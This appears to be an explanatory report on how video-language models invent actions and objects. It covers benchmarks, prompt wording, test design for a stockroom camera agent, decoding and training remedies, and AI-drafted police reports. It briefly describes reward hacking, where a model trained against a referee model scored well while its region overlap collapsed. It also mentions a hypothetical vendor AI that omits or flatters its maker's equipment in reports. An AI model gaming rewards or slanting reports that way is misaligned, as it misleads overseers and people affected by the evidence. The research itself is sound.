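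The model was wrong more often about general-purpose actions, such as "pick up" and "put down", than about actions specific to an object. Among strongly associated actions, it was right about 67 per cent of the time for the most object-specific ones and 22 to 30 per cent for the rest. Taking a box off a shelf is a general-purpose action, so a stockroom test needs plenty of clips in which someone handles a box without taking it.

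The third trigger is similarity between clips. Some pairs come from the same source video, with the action present in only one clip. As the two clips became more alike, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the clip without the action fell from 61 to 12.5 per cent. This is a concern for surveillance, because clips from a fixed camera nearly all look alike.

Chen and colleagues also word each question in two ways, asking whether the video shows the action and whether it shows no one doing it. Their strictest score requires correct answers to both wordings for both clips, which random guessing would achieve 6.25 per cent of the time. On clips that stopped before the expected ending, eight of the ten models scored below that, and the best, Tarsier2-7B, scored 9.3 per cent. All ten are open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do much better.

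Giving a model more frames can make it invent actions more often. On the questions about objects, going from 2 frames to 128 raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 29 to 67 per cent on actions that were present, but lowered it from 74 to 51 per cent on actions that were absent. An operator who raises the frame rate to catch brief events should therefore repeat the test for invented ones.

### Questions that assume an answer

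The wording of a request can also lead a model to invent details. In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (April 2026) tested nine open models on 800 synthetic still images. Each image was meant to lack the requested information: a legible name on a badge, a readable time on a clock, or an expected object. The researchers used five prompts of increasing force for each image. For a badge, the mildest was "Is the name clearly visible in this image? Answer Yes or No." The next asked the model to "attempt to transcribe the name", and the strongest demanded the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

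| Model | Invention rate, mildest prompt | Invention rate, strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 38.6% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4% | 37.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Gemma's rate peaked at 13.5 per cent on the middle prompt, so testing only the extreme prompts would have missed that peak. InternVL2.5-8B's rate stayed between 14 and 15 per cent on every prompt.

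One model was asked for the time on an unreadable clock, with increasingly forceful prompts. It first answered that the time wasn't clearly visible. Under more pressure it invented a time of about 10:10 and added that advertisements for clocks often use that time. Under the strongest prompt it answered 9:07.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the differences to tone alone, but the prompts also change in other ways. The mildest badge prompt asks whether a name is visible, while the others assume there is one. For missing objects, the stronger prompts tell the model to answer "present" when it is uncertain, so some of the "inventions" result from following instructions. About a tenth of the images also failed an automated check that they were built as intended. The study shows that wording affects the results, but it can't separate the effect of a false assumption from the effect of a forceful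 tone.

A stockroom test can separate them by asking about the same clip in three ways:

1. "Does the clip show what happened to the box?"
2. "How did the person take the box?"
3. "You must state how the person took the box. Do not say that it is unclear."

The correct response to all three is that the clip doesn't show anyone taking the box. If the agent gets the first right and the second wrong, it has accepted the assumption that the person took the box. If it fails only on the third, the pressure caused the error. Large models need this test too, given how often GPT-6.1 Terra accepted false assumptions about what a video showed.

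### Good scores with most of the picture missing

A model can score well on a benchmark without examining the relevant detail. In *Seeing without Looking* (May 2026), Lan, Sun and colleagues tested this on POPE, a widely used hallucination benchmark made up of questions about whether a still image contains a given object. When they deleted three-quarters of the visual tokens at random, the accuracy of two small models fell by only about 3 points.

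That result sounds more alarming than it is. The vision encoder had already mixed information from across the image, so the remaining tokens could still describe the deleted parts. When the researchers blacked out three-quarters of the picture itself, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy fell from 96 to 81 per cent, and with no image it fell to 50 per cent. The models do use the picture, but a rough impression of the scene is often enough for a correct answer. (Models also keep much of their accuracy on some other tests with no images at all, as Asadi and colleagues found.)

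The results were more worrying when the researchers replaced only the object in question with something unrelated. The six models they tested still reported the original object in 27 to 63 per cent of cases. LLaVA-1.5-7B did this most often, although it had scored 94 per cent on the ordinary questions. An agent with the same weakness might report a box on a shelf because the room looks like a stockroom. A test can expose this with two clips that match except for the box.

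### Yes-or-no questions and free descriptions

Yes-or-no questions are easy to mark, but an agent usually has to describe what happened. A yes-or-no question mentions the event, so it doesn't test whether the model would add that event unprompted. The two formats can give very different results. When Chen and colleagues asked Tarsier2-7B whether a shortened clip showed the missing ending, it wrongly answered "yes" 52 per cent of the time. When they asked it to describe the actions in such clips, it added the ending in 5.7 per cent of its descriptions. Qwen3-VL-8B's rates were 96 and 57 per cent.

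On EventHallusion, by contrast, GPT-4o did better on yes-or-no questions than on descriptions. It got 92 per cent of the questions right, but only 48 per cent of its descriptions of the rare-event videos matched the event. A model can correctly deny that a car waited at a crossing and still fail to mention that it drove along the crossing. Both omissions and inventions therefore lower the description score.

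As with ARGUS, a low invention rate should be read alongside a measure of omissions. Tarsier2's 5.7 per cent counts only the missing ending, so it doesn't show how much of the visible action the descriptions covered. AMBER, a still-image description benchmark that Lan and colleagues also used, reports both how often a description mentions absent objects and how much of the labeled content it covers. A local test should also measure both invention and coverage, using a list of each clip's main visible events that a person writes beforehand.

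### Finding the step that failed

An operator can't tell from an overall error rate what to fix. Gong and colleagues asked three video systems 2,522 questions about long videos and controlled which part of the video each system received. By changing one step at a time, they separated errors in locating the right moment, observing it and reasoning about it.

The systems answered 29 to 31 per cent of the questions correctly when given a random stretch of video, and 47 to 49 per cent when given the stretch that contained the answer. The two agents that could choose their own stretch got 34 and 36 per cent, only about a quarter of the possible improvement over a random choice. Removing or replacing half the frames within the right stretch changed accuracy by at most about 5 points. On a smaller set of questions, making the right stretch up to eight times longer had almost no effect on accuracy.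 An agent can therefore load a generous margin around the relevant moment.

Gong and colleagues conclude that locating the right stretch is the main source of error. Their changes to that step made the most difference, but the systems still answered more than half the questions incorrectly when they had the right stretch, and better searching would not have fixed those answers. The experiment measured wrong answers of every kind, so it doesn't show which step produces the most invented content.

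An operator can apply a simpler version of this method to each failed test item by first rerunning it with only the relevant seconds of video. If the agent now gets it right, the original problem was probably locating those seconds. If it still fails, the operator can ask it to list what is visible at each moment. Errors in that list suggest a problem with observation, while a wrong conclusion from a correct list suggests a problem with reasoning.

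### A test plan for one deployment

For the stockroom agent, a small test could have four groups of items, all in the format of the real camera:

| Group | Number | What the agent receives | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pairs | 100 pairs | Two staged clips with the same person and shelf. In one, the person takes a box in full view. In the other, they touch it and leave it there. | Reports the taking in the first clip only |
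| Hidden outcomes | 200 clips | Clips in which someone blocks the view of the box, or which end too early | Describes what is visible and says that the outcome is not shown |
| Blank inputs | 50 requests | A black video, a missing attachment or a file that won't open | Reports the problem |
| Ordinary footage | 100 clips | Clips chosen at random from the camera's archive | Describes the main events without adding any |

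The test should use the same prompt, frame rate and resolution as the real system. The staged pairs should vary who takes the box, what they wear and which clip comes first, so the agent can't use those details as clues. For the hidden outcomes, the operator can ask both a neutral and a leading question and report the results separately.

Two people should agree on the correct answers before the agent sees any clips. This takes time, but automatically generated answers can be wrong. When people checked VidHalluc's automatically generated questions and answers, they corrected about 11 per cent of them.

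The number of items determines how precise the result is. If the agent invents something in a share *p* of *n* items, the approximate margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is

*1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

This formula doesn't work when the agent makes no errors, so the last column below gives the highest true error rate that is still plausible in that case.

| Items | Margin if the measured rate is 10% | Upper limit if there are no errors |
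|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 3.0% |
| 200 | ±4.2 points | 1.5% |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | 0.7% |

It is best to set the pass mark before running the test. Suppose the operator wants to be 95 per cent confident that the agent invents an outcome in fewer than 5 per cent of hidden-outcome clips. To pass, the agent can invent an outcome in at most one of 100 clips, or four of 200.

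These figures assume that the items are independent. Ten questions about one clip provide less information than ten questions about ten clips, and clips from a single afternoon may share lighting and people. Gong and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their margins from whole videos instead of single questions. An operator can simply use one clip per item, or one pair per item for the altered clips, and draw the clips from several weeks.

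The error rate on clips with hidden outcomes is not the everyday error rate, because the test contains a much higher proportion of difficult clips than the archive does. If 2 per cent of real clips hide the outcome and the agent invents an outcome in 10 per cent of those, that adds only two inventions per thousand clips. The ordinary footage gives a better estimate of the overall rate, while the clips with hidden outcomes show how often the agent is likely to invent an answer when someone asks about a missing box.

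After any change to the model, prompt or frame rate, the operator should rerun the same items and count those whose result changed. Suppose the new version passes 12 items that the old one failed and fails 3 that the old one passed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. A split of 9 to 6 could easily be due to chance.

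## Training and decoding methods that reduce invented observations

If an agent still invents actions when it has the right frames and a careful prompt, the remaining option is to change the model itself. The simplest methods change only how the model chooses each word. Others add a small trained part, retrain the model on pairs of good and bad examples, or reward it for pointing to the right evidence. Most of these methods need access to a model's internals, so researchers have tested them mainly on open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

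### Comparing the real video with a damaged one

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score and usually picks the highest. Contrastive decoding calculates these scores twice, once with the real video and once with a damaged version, and combines them:

*adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the real video − α × score with the damaged video*

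The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model has written "The person" about the stockroom clip and α is 0.5. "Takes" scores 5.0 with both the real video and the damaged one, because people at shelves usually take things. Its adjusted score is therefore still 5.0. "Stands" scores 4.8 with the real video and 4.0 with the damaged one, so its adjusted score is 1.5 × 4.8 − 0.5 × 4.0 = 5.2, and the model writes "stands". A cut-off excludes tokens that scored poorly with the real video, since the subtraction could otherwise raise the scores of nonsensical tokens too far.

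Zhang and colleagues, who built EventHallusion, introduced a version for video called temporal contrastive decoding. It damages the video by dropping frames, which keeps the objects but loses most of the movement. When they compared 32 frames with 8 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions rose from 64.8 to 67.5 per cent. Two other models gained 2 to 3 points. The method needs tuning, because raising α to 1 made the results much worse, and using a single frame as the damaged video lowered accuracy to slightly below normal.

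*Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*, from October 2026, tailors the damage to each question. The method measures the share of the model's attention (the weight it gives to each token) that goes to visual tokens just before the answer starts. It then changes the visual features slightly to lower this share, and uses the altered features as the damaged video. The table shows scores on two hallucination tests, in per cent.

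| Model | VideoHallucer: normal | Dropped frames | Attention-guided | EventHallusion: normal | Dropped frames | Attention-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46.5 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.0 | 51.6 | 53.3 | 49.2 | 51.3 | 52.3 |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 27.9 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 23.4 | 24.8 | 35.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 26.4 | 24.5 | 25.7 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 52.2 |

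The attention-guided method also slightly improved all four models' scores on MVBench, a test of general video understanding. Answers took 3.8 to 6.3 times as long as normal with this method, and about twice as long as normal with frame dropping. The attention-guided method's slowest step runs once per question, so the relative slowdown should be smaller for a long report.

Dropping frames raised every EventHallusion score and lowered every VideoHallucer score. This may be because the correct answer to many of EventHallusion's questions is "no", so a model can score higher by saying "no" more often, while VideoHallucer's paired questions penalize that habit. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations*, report a clear case of this with SmartSight, which generates several answers and keeps the one that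 seems least hallucinated. It raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's EventHallusion score from 49 to 62 per cent but halved its VideoHallucer score, because the model now answered "yes" far too rarely. In the same tests, dropping frames slightly lowered both models' EventHallusion scores, so the earlier gain from dropping frames depends on the setup.

Contrastive decoding could also worsen some errors in the stockroom. It suppresses guesses that the model would make even from a damaged video, but some wrong guesses get stronger as the model gets more visual information, as with the missing water entries in MoHallBench. The real video could then raise the wrong word's score more than the damaged video does, and subtracting the damaged video's scores would make the error worse. An operator should therefore test the method on clips with hidden outcomes before using it.

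### Adjusting the video's features

Gao and colleagues' own method, ViSSRes, places a small network between the vision encoder and the language model. The network adds a correction to the features of the video:

*adjusted features = original features + correction*

The researchers trained only this network, on 3,000 videos with descriptions, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The first training goal was to match features across frames, so that a path from one feature through later frames and back ends where it began. The second was to make the correct description more likely. With only the first goal, accuracy on EventHallusion fell to zero under one training setting, apparently because the language model could no longer interpret the features.

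With both goals, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's EventHallusion accuracy rose from 48.7 to 68.5 per cent, so its error rate fell by 38.6 per cent. The 40.69 per cent cut in the hallucination rate given in the paper's abstract is actually the relative rise in accuracy. The model's VideoHallucer score rose only from 38.0 to 38.3 per cent.

Video-LLaVA improved on both tests, and its VideoHallucer score rose from 16.8 to 27.5 per cent. The share of its errors that were a wrong "yes" fell from 91 to 51 per cent, so part of the gain came from reducing its bias towards agreeing with the question. That would help with leading questions, but it doesn't show that the model detects movement better. ViSSRes adds almost nothing to the answering time, and scores on two general tests rose slightly. But both models are old, and the network would have to be retrained for any other model.

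### Training on videos that differ in one action

Preference training changes the model's weights by showing it pairs of examples, one better than the other. Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *CounterVid*, made such pairs from synthetic videos that share a scene but show different actions:

1. Software picks one frame from a short real clip.
2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, proposes several actions that could plausibly follow from that frame.
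3. For each action, an image editor draws how the scene would look at the end. The language model checks the picture and can ask for changes, with up to five attempts.
4. A video generator fills in the movement between the two frames, which gives a clip of about three seconds.

To teach the order of events, the researchers join several of these clips and then rearrange them. The result is 26,167 pairs, about half on actions and half on order. In a text pair, the video stays the same and the model should prefer the correct answer to one that describes another clip. In a video pair, the answer stays the same and the model should assign it a higher probability with the matching video than with the altered one, which it can't do without using the video.

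Training uses direct preference optimization, which minimizes

*loss = −log σ(β × (r⁺ − r⁻))*

Here *r* is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model, with *r⁺* for the preferred example and *r⁻* for the other. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the trained model may move from the original. The loss falls as *r⁺* increases relative to *r⁻*.

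The table gives accuracy, in per cent, before training, after training on text pairs alone, and after training on both kinds.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: before | Text pairs | Both | InternVL3-9B: before | Text pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterVid's own test | 57.8 | 63.9 | 66.2 | 53.8 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| VidHalluc, order of events | 82.7 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 39.3 | 83.5 | 88.8 |
| EventHallusion | 70.1 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 64.6 | 73.5 | 73.7 |
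| VideoHallucer | 54.1 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 54.6 | 59.5 | 58.9 |
| VideoHallu | 38.2 | 39.8 | 39.3 | 26.5 | 25.5 | 25.7 |
| TempCompass, matching captions | 76.2 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 69.5 |

The gains carry over best to questions about order, which the training targets directly. They are smaller on other tasks, and InternVL3 got worse at matching captions to videos. Text pairs account for about three-quarters of Qwen's gain on CounterVid's own test and nine-tenths of InternVL3's, so swapping the videos adds less than one might expect from such an elaborate method.

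The effect on free descriptions is less clear. Qwen's accuracy rose by only about one point when it had to name an action in its own words, compared with 15 points on yes-or-no questions about order. InternVL3 gained 13 points on free answers. These figures don't measure how much of a video the models would leave out of a longer description.

The training data has flaws too. Ten evaluators reviewed 300 pairs sampled from the test portion and judged 88 per cent of the labels correct. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn from flaws in the generated pictures.

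A bigger gap for the stockroom is that CounterVid teaches a model to choose between visible actions. The researchers noticed that the model was more cautious when the evidence was partly hidden, but they give no figures. An operator could add training pairs in which a person blocks the view and the preferred answer says what the clip doesn't show. The operator would also need clear clips in which the preferred answer names the action, or the model might learn to abstain on everything.

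### Rewarding the model for pointing to the evidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for where it points as well as for its answer. Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Open-o3-Video*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give a time and draw a box around each object it mentions while reasoning. They first fine-tuned it on 30,000 worked examples, then used 36,000 more for reinforcement learning with this reward:

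*reward = answer + time + region + format*

- The answer term is 1 for a correct multiple-choice answer and 0 for a wrong one. Other tasks earn partial credit.
- When the correct moment is known, the time term averages *exp(−d² ÷ 2s²)* over the cited times, where *d* is the distance in seconds to the nearest correct moment and *s* is the tolerance.
- The region term measures how much each box overlaps the correct one, as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. It counts only if the cited time is close enough.
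- The format term is 1 if the model writes its objects, boxes and times correctly, 0.5 if it only separates reasoning from answer, and 0 otherwise.

The tolerance *s* shrinks during training. A time two seconds off would earn 0.88 with a tolerance of four seconds but only 0.14 with a tolerance of one. Without a loose tolerance at the start, an untrained model would seldom cite a time close enough to earn anything for its boxes.

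On V-STAR, which has questions about what happened, when and where, correct answers rose from 33.5 to 61.0 per cent. Average overlap with the correct period rose from 15.4 to 24.5 per cent, and with the correct region from 17.0 to 25.4 per cent, so many of the times and regions given were still poor matches. Gains on general tests were mostly small, and the largest was 10 points on a test of reasoning about long videos. Video-R1, which reasons without marking regions with boxes, scored almost the same on that test.

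The correct boxes and times are expensive to label. Xia, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *SER*, replaced them with a referee, a second model that knows the correct answer and looks at each cited region. For each region the reward is

*time × relevance × placement*

with every factor between 0 and 1. The referee judges whether the region supports the answer and whether the box fits the object. The time factor checks only that the cited time is near a frame the model received. This raised V-STAR's combined score from Open-o3-Video's 46.6 to 49.6 per cent. Results on other tests were mixed, with a gain of almost 5 points on WorldSense and losses of less than 1 point on two others.

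The results depend heavily on how the rewards are weighted. When Xia and colleagues doubled the weight on the referee's score, overlap with the correct region fell from 18.5 to 0.5 per cent. They compare this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task. The referee's ratings agreed fairly well with people's on 750 samples, but that agreement may not hold for a model trained on the referee's score.

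### Did the answer depend on the cited evidence?

A model can cite the right seconds of a video and still take its answer from other frames or from its language prior. None of these rewards checks for that. The direct test is to remove the cited footage and see whether the answer changes more than when other footage is removed.

Meng and colleagues tried this on 150 questions. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points when the frames nearest the cited times were removed and by 0.7 points when random frames were removed. Those drops amount to four questions and one question, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

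Shu, De Min and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?*, ran a much larger test in November. They inserted a short action clip into each of 725 unrelated videos and asked questions that only the inserted clip could answer. Their measure, ReGAP, uses the probability *p* that a model gives its original answer:

*c = logit(average p without a random stretch) − logit(p without the cited stretch)*

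*ReGAP = average c ÷ average size of logit(p with the whole video)*

where *logit(p) = log(p ÷ (1 − p))*. Suppose a model is 95 per cent sure of its answer, 94 per cent sure without a random stretch and 60 per cent sure without the cited one. For that question alone, ReGAP would be about 0.8. A score of 0 means that the cited stretch matters no more than any other.

| Model | Correct answers | Cited stretch matches the evidence | ReGAP |
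|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (starting model) | 57.2% | 46.0% | 0.60 |
| Open-o3-Video | 66.8% | 42.9% | 0.27 |
| VisionCoach | 65.8% | 62.3% | 0.47 |
| Video-o3 | 67.3% | 64.7% | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (starting model) | 57.4% | 55.5% | 0.71 |
| Open-o3-Video-v2 | 65.5% | 77.4% | 0.60 |

Nine of the ten models trained to cite evidence depended on it less than the model they started from. The tenth, Video-o3, depended on it very slightly more. Open-o3-Video-v2, a 2026 successor, points to evidence much more accurately than its starting model but still depends less on the evidence it points to.

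Shu and colleagues trace this partly to the training data. In a mixture of existing training sets, only about a tenth of the samples had a marked stretch that was both necessary and sufficient to answer the question. They built 20,000 samples that met both conditions and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them, which raised its ReGAP to 1.07 and accuracy to 59.4 per cent.

After fine-tuning, rewarding the model only for citing the right location made it depend more on the cited stretch, while rewarding correct answers made it depend less, probably because an answer reward also reinforces correct answers with wrong citations. Both rewards improved accuracy by a similar amount.

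Blacking out only the boxes a model cites can understate how much it uses an object, because the object may still be visible in other frames. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) compared blacking out the boxes that small models cited with blacking out equal areas elsewhere. In simulated scenes of colliding objects, blacking out the cited boxes made 9.7 per cent of correct answers wrong, against 4.5 per cent for the other areas. In real videos the figures were 2.3 and 2.1 per cent, although the boxes were usually on the right object. The models cited boxes in about two frames, while the object was visible in 14 of 16. When the researchers hid the object in every frame, the figures rose to 10.2 and 5.5 per cent.

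### What a user of a closed model can do

Users who can access a model only through a company's service generally can't use contrastive decoding, which has to combine two sets of scores before choosing each token. The attention-guided version also needs the model's internal gradients, which show how each feature affects attention. ViSSRes has to run inside the model. Preference training and reinforcement learning change the model's weights, so they are possible only if the company offers training on video.

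The removal test still works, because it needs only the video and the answers. An operator can black out the cited seconds and ask the question again, then do the same with other stretches of the same length and compare the answers. Repeating each version several times helps separate real changes from random variation. The test works best for brief events. For example, blacking out 04:05 wouldn't change the answer that a box was on the shelf, because the box is also visible in the seconds around it.

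A claim can pass the test because it depends on the cited footage, even if the footage doesn't support it. Suppose a video shows a person at a shelf but never shows anyone taking the box, and an agent reports that the person took it, citing 04:10 to 04:20. Blacking out those seconds might well make the claim disappear, because the agent would no longer see anyone at the shelf.

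## AI-drafted police reports and the limits of human review

No training method or automatic check catches every unsupported claim, so organizations that use AI drafts usually have a person read and approve them. Police reports are the best-documented example. Most US convictions come from guilty pleas, so the police report is often the main account behind the outcome of a case, as Fradella and White (2026) point out in *AI is writing police reports*.

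### How Draft One writes a report

Axon makes Tasers and, according to the digital rights group EFF, supplies more body cameras to US police than any other company. In spring 2024 it announced Draft One, which transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative. The law review article *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* describes officers filling in a few factual blanks in the draft and submitting the edited version as the official account. Hundreds of US police departments now use Draft One.

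AI-drafted police reports are appealing because they can save time and include details an officer doesn't remember. Fortune (2024) reported that an Oklahoma City sergeant, who would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing up a search, got a draft in eight seconds. The draft included the color of a getaway car, which another officer had mentioned but the sergeant didn't remember hearing.

But a transcript leaves out anything nobody said aloud. A draft made from the stockroom's audio would not mention the red jacket, the shelf or the box unless someone had talked about them. Leaving blanks for the officer to fill in solves only part of this problem. Software can include a blank for a license plate number because most traffic reports need one, but nothing in a transcript would prompt it to include one for a hand that moved out of view.

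The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes other products that take typed facts from the officer, interview the officer aloud, or analyze the video as well as the sound.

Adding video doesn't remove the need for review. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four experimental systems on 27 British body-camera recordings totalling 118 minutes. The recordings didn't support 13.6 per cent of the events reported by the system that did best overall. That system also attributed 27.7 per cent of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, for example by giving an officer's words to a member of the public. The recordings came mostly from news outlets and included many severe incidents, so everyday footage might produce fewer errors. Police have not used any of the four systems on real cases.

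### An absurd error and a plausible one

In December 2025, software at the Heber City Police Department in Utah drafted a report stating that an officer had turned into a frog. The officer's camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* (2026) attributes the error to Draft One, but that isn't certain because the department was also testing a rival product, Code Four.

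Any officer who read the draft would spot the mistake about the frog without replaying the recording. A crime film would be more dangerous, because a character's shout of "He's got a gun" could appear in the report as a witness's words without looking odd.

Fradella and White describe an error of this more plausible kind, which Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats" against a woman's life. On the recording, the woman said there were "no threats or anything like that". An officer caught the mistake only because police were testing the tool on a past case.

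A reviewer can reject the frog from general knowledge, but has to remember what the woman said or go back to the recording to reject the threat. Most sentences in a draft are correct, so a busy officer has little reason to check any particular one against the recording.

In a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University research project described in the Federation of American Scientists memo, experienced officers tried to correct prewritten reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of these errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The memo doesn't give a detection rate. The officers had no training in editing AI text, so trained officers might do better.

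### Testing whether officers read the draft

Draft One has an optional setting meant to catch careless review. Administrators can have the software insert obvious errors that the officer must correct before saving the report, according to the Missouri Sheriffs' Association's *AI police report writing ahead* (2025). Techdirt quotes an account of a video in which Axon's chief executive said most agencies leave this setting off.

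Even when the setting is on, it tests only whether the officer read the text, because an officer can delete a silly sentence without checking the report against the recording. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests planting the kinds of errors that AI tends to make and tracking whether officers correct them.

Plausible planted errors would also let a department estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose the software plants 20 errors in a month's drafts and officers correct 14 of them, or 70 per cent. If they also correct 35 real errors in the same drafts, the likely total is

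*35 ÷ 0.70 = 50*

so about 15 real errors remain. The estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. The software also has to remove any planted error that the officer misses, or the test itself would put false statements into evidence.

### Time saved and time spent checking

The strongest evidence on time comes from a randomized trial with 85 officers and 755 reports at the Manchester Police Department in New Hampshire, described in the preprint *No Man's Hand* (2024). Only some of the officers had Draft One, and the researchers compared the times at which officers started and filed their reports. The trial found no time saving, although Axon had promised in its marketing to save 82 per cent of report-writing time and Ian Adams, who led the study, had expected some saving. Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, discusses the trial in RTI International's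 podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026).

Officers saved time on typing but spent it removing irrelevant material, fixing mistakes and adding facts that the draft had missed. Yet about half of them later told the researchers that the tool had saved time. A department that evaluates such a tool by asking its staff could easily conclude, wrongly, that it saves time.

Manchester stopped using Draft One in 2024. Anchorage, Alaska, did the same after a three-month trial. According to EFF, its deputy chief told a local news organization that reviewing the drafts had reduced the time saved. However, Sergeant Rick Keel of Heber City told FOX 13 News that he was saving six to eight hours a week. He may be right about his own work, since he would otherwise spend one to two hours on a report, but he estimated the figure rather than measuring it.

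The trial tested an early version of the product, and language models have improved a great deal since 2024. A better draft would need fewer corrections, but officers would still have to compare it with the recording to know how many it needed.

### What supervisors notice and approve

Supervisors usually give police reports a second review. Adams and colleagues tested this step with 80 reports from the trial, 20 of which officers had written with Draft One. Ninety-two supervisors, who averaged almost 22 years' experience approving reports, made 354 evaluations. Neither they nor the researchers running the study knew which reports involved AI.

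The supervisors could not tell the two kinds of report apart better than chance, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. ACLU of Oregon quotes Adams's estimate that using AI moves a report from about the 50th percentile for accuracy to the 36th. Overall quality did not clearly differ, and supervisors approved about 22 per cent of each kind.

The accuracy result is suggestive but not conclusive. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time, and the researchers tested six qualities, which made at least one such result more likely. The estimates for all six favored the reports written without AI, but ratings of the same report tend to rise and fall together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. The supervisors also judged how accurate each report seemed rather than counting its errors against the footage.

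Supervisors also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect from a tool that has only a transcript, but approved them just as often. ACLU of Oregon takes the ratings as a sign that AI prose doesn't fool experienced managers, but the equal approval rates suggest otherwise. A supervisor who notices that something is missing still needs a reason to reject the report, and someone who reads only the report can't tell what the camera saw.

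### How a draft can change a memory

An officer who reviews a draft is also a witness, and reading a false account can change what a witness remembers. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 432 people. Participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false details, and then took memory tests. The false details significantly impaired participants' memory and influenced how they perceived the incident, especially among those who identified strongly with the police.

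Actively looking for errors in the report and watching the body-camera footage largely reduced these effects. But the participants had only read about the incident, whereas an officer remembers things that the camera never recorded, so footage can't correct every false memory.

Writing also helps people remember. In the RTI podcast, Adams argues that an officer who only reviews a report will probably recall less of it a year later, when the case reaches court. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, says the worst outcome is an officer testifying under cross-examination that the AI wrote the report and they just signed it.

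### Should departments use the drafts at all?

Departments that adopt the software usually point to staff shortages. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026) describes Michigan departments struggling to staff basic functions, and reports Axon's more modest claim that Draft One halves writing time. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites a survey in which 62 per cent of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports. Saving even a little of that time would matter to them. A transcript can also preserve words that an officer has forgotten.

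The ACLU (2024), a US civil liberties organization, opposes AI-drafted police reports and warns in a white paper that transcription errors can compound the language model's own fabrications. ACLU of Oregon adds that the contamination of officers' memories isn't "even theoretically solvable". That goes too far, because Spearing and colleagues reduced the effect with simple safeguards, and officers can write down what they remember before reading the draft.

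In August 2026 the ACLU raised another objection. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that a company selling both report-writing software and other police equipment has an interest in how the reports describe that equipment. It could train its AI to leave out the use of its products or make them look good. For example, a draft might record that a Taser worked but omit that it failed at first. The argument concerns incentives and does not prove that any company has done this. But such omissions would be hard to catch in review, because an officer can correct a false sentence more easily than notice a missing one.

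Adams wants vendors to disclose the instructions their software sends to the language model with each transcript. Many companies keep these secret as intellectual property, so even the officer who signs the report can't read them. Disclosure would expose an instruction to play down a product, though not a bias from training.

Prosecutors have to defend reports written with AI in court, and some, including the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office in Seattle, do not accept them. The office's memo, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, describes an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene. An error like that may not affect the case, but defense lawyers can raise it whenever the officer who certified the report testifies again. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) says the Wayne County prosecutor in Michigan has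 urged caution.

R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) describes the case for automated report writing as unproven but supports AI that helps people find things in footage. In Spokane County, Washington, a supervisor will be able to type "step out of the vehicle" and jump to the moment of an arrest. A wrong search result wastes a minute, so this seems a safer use of the technology than drafting reports, where a wrong sentence can become evidence.

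### Disclosure and first drafts

Congress has passed no law specifically on AI-written police reports. The Federation of American Scientists memo lists two states that have: Utah and California.

Utah's law, SB 180, requires police agencies to have a policy on which AI tools employees may use and for what. An AI-assisted report must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they checked it for accuracy.

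California's SB 524 also requires a disclaimer. The governor signed the bill on October 10, 2025, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. Agencies must keep the AI's first draft and a record of later changes, and vendors can't sell the information they receive.

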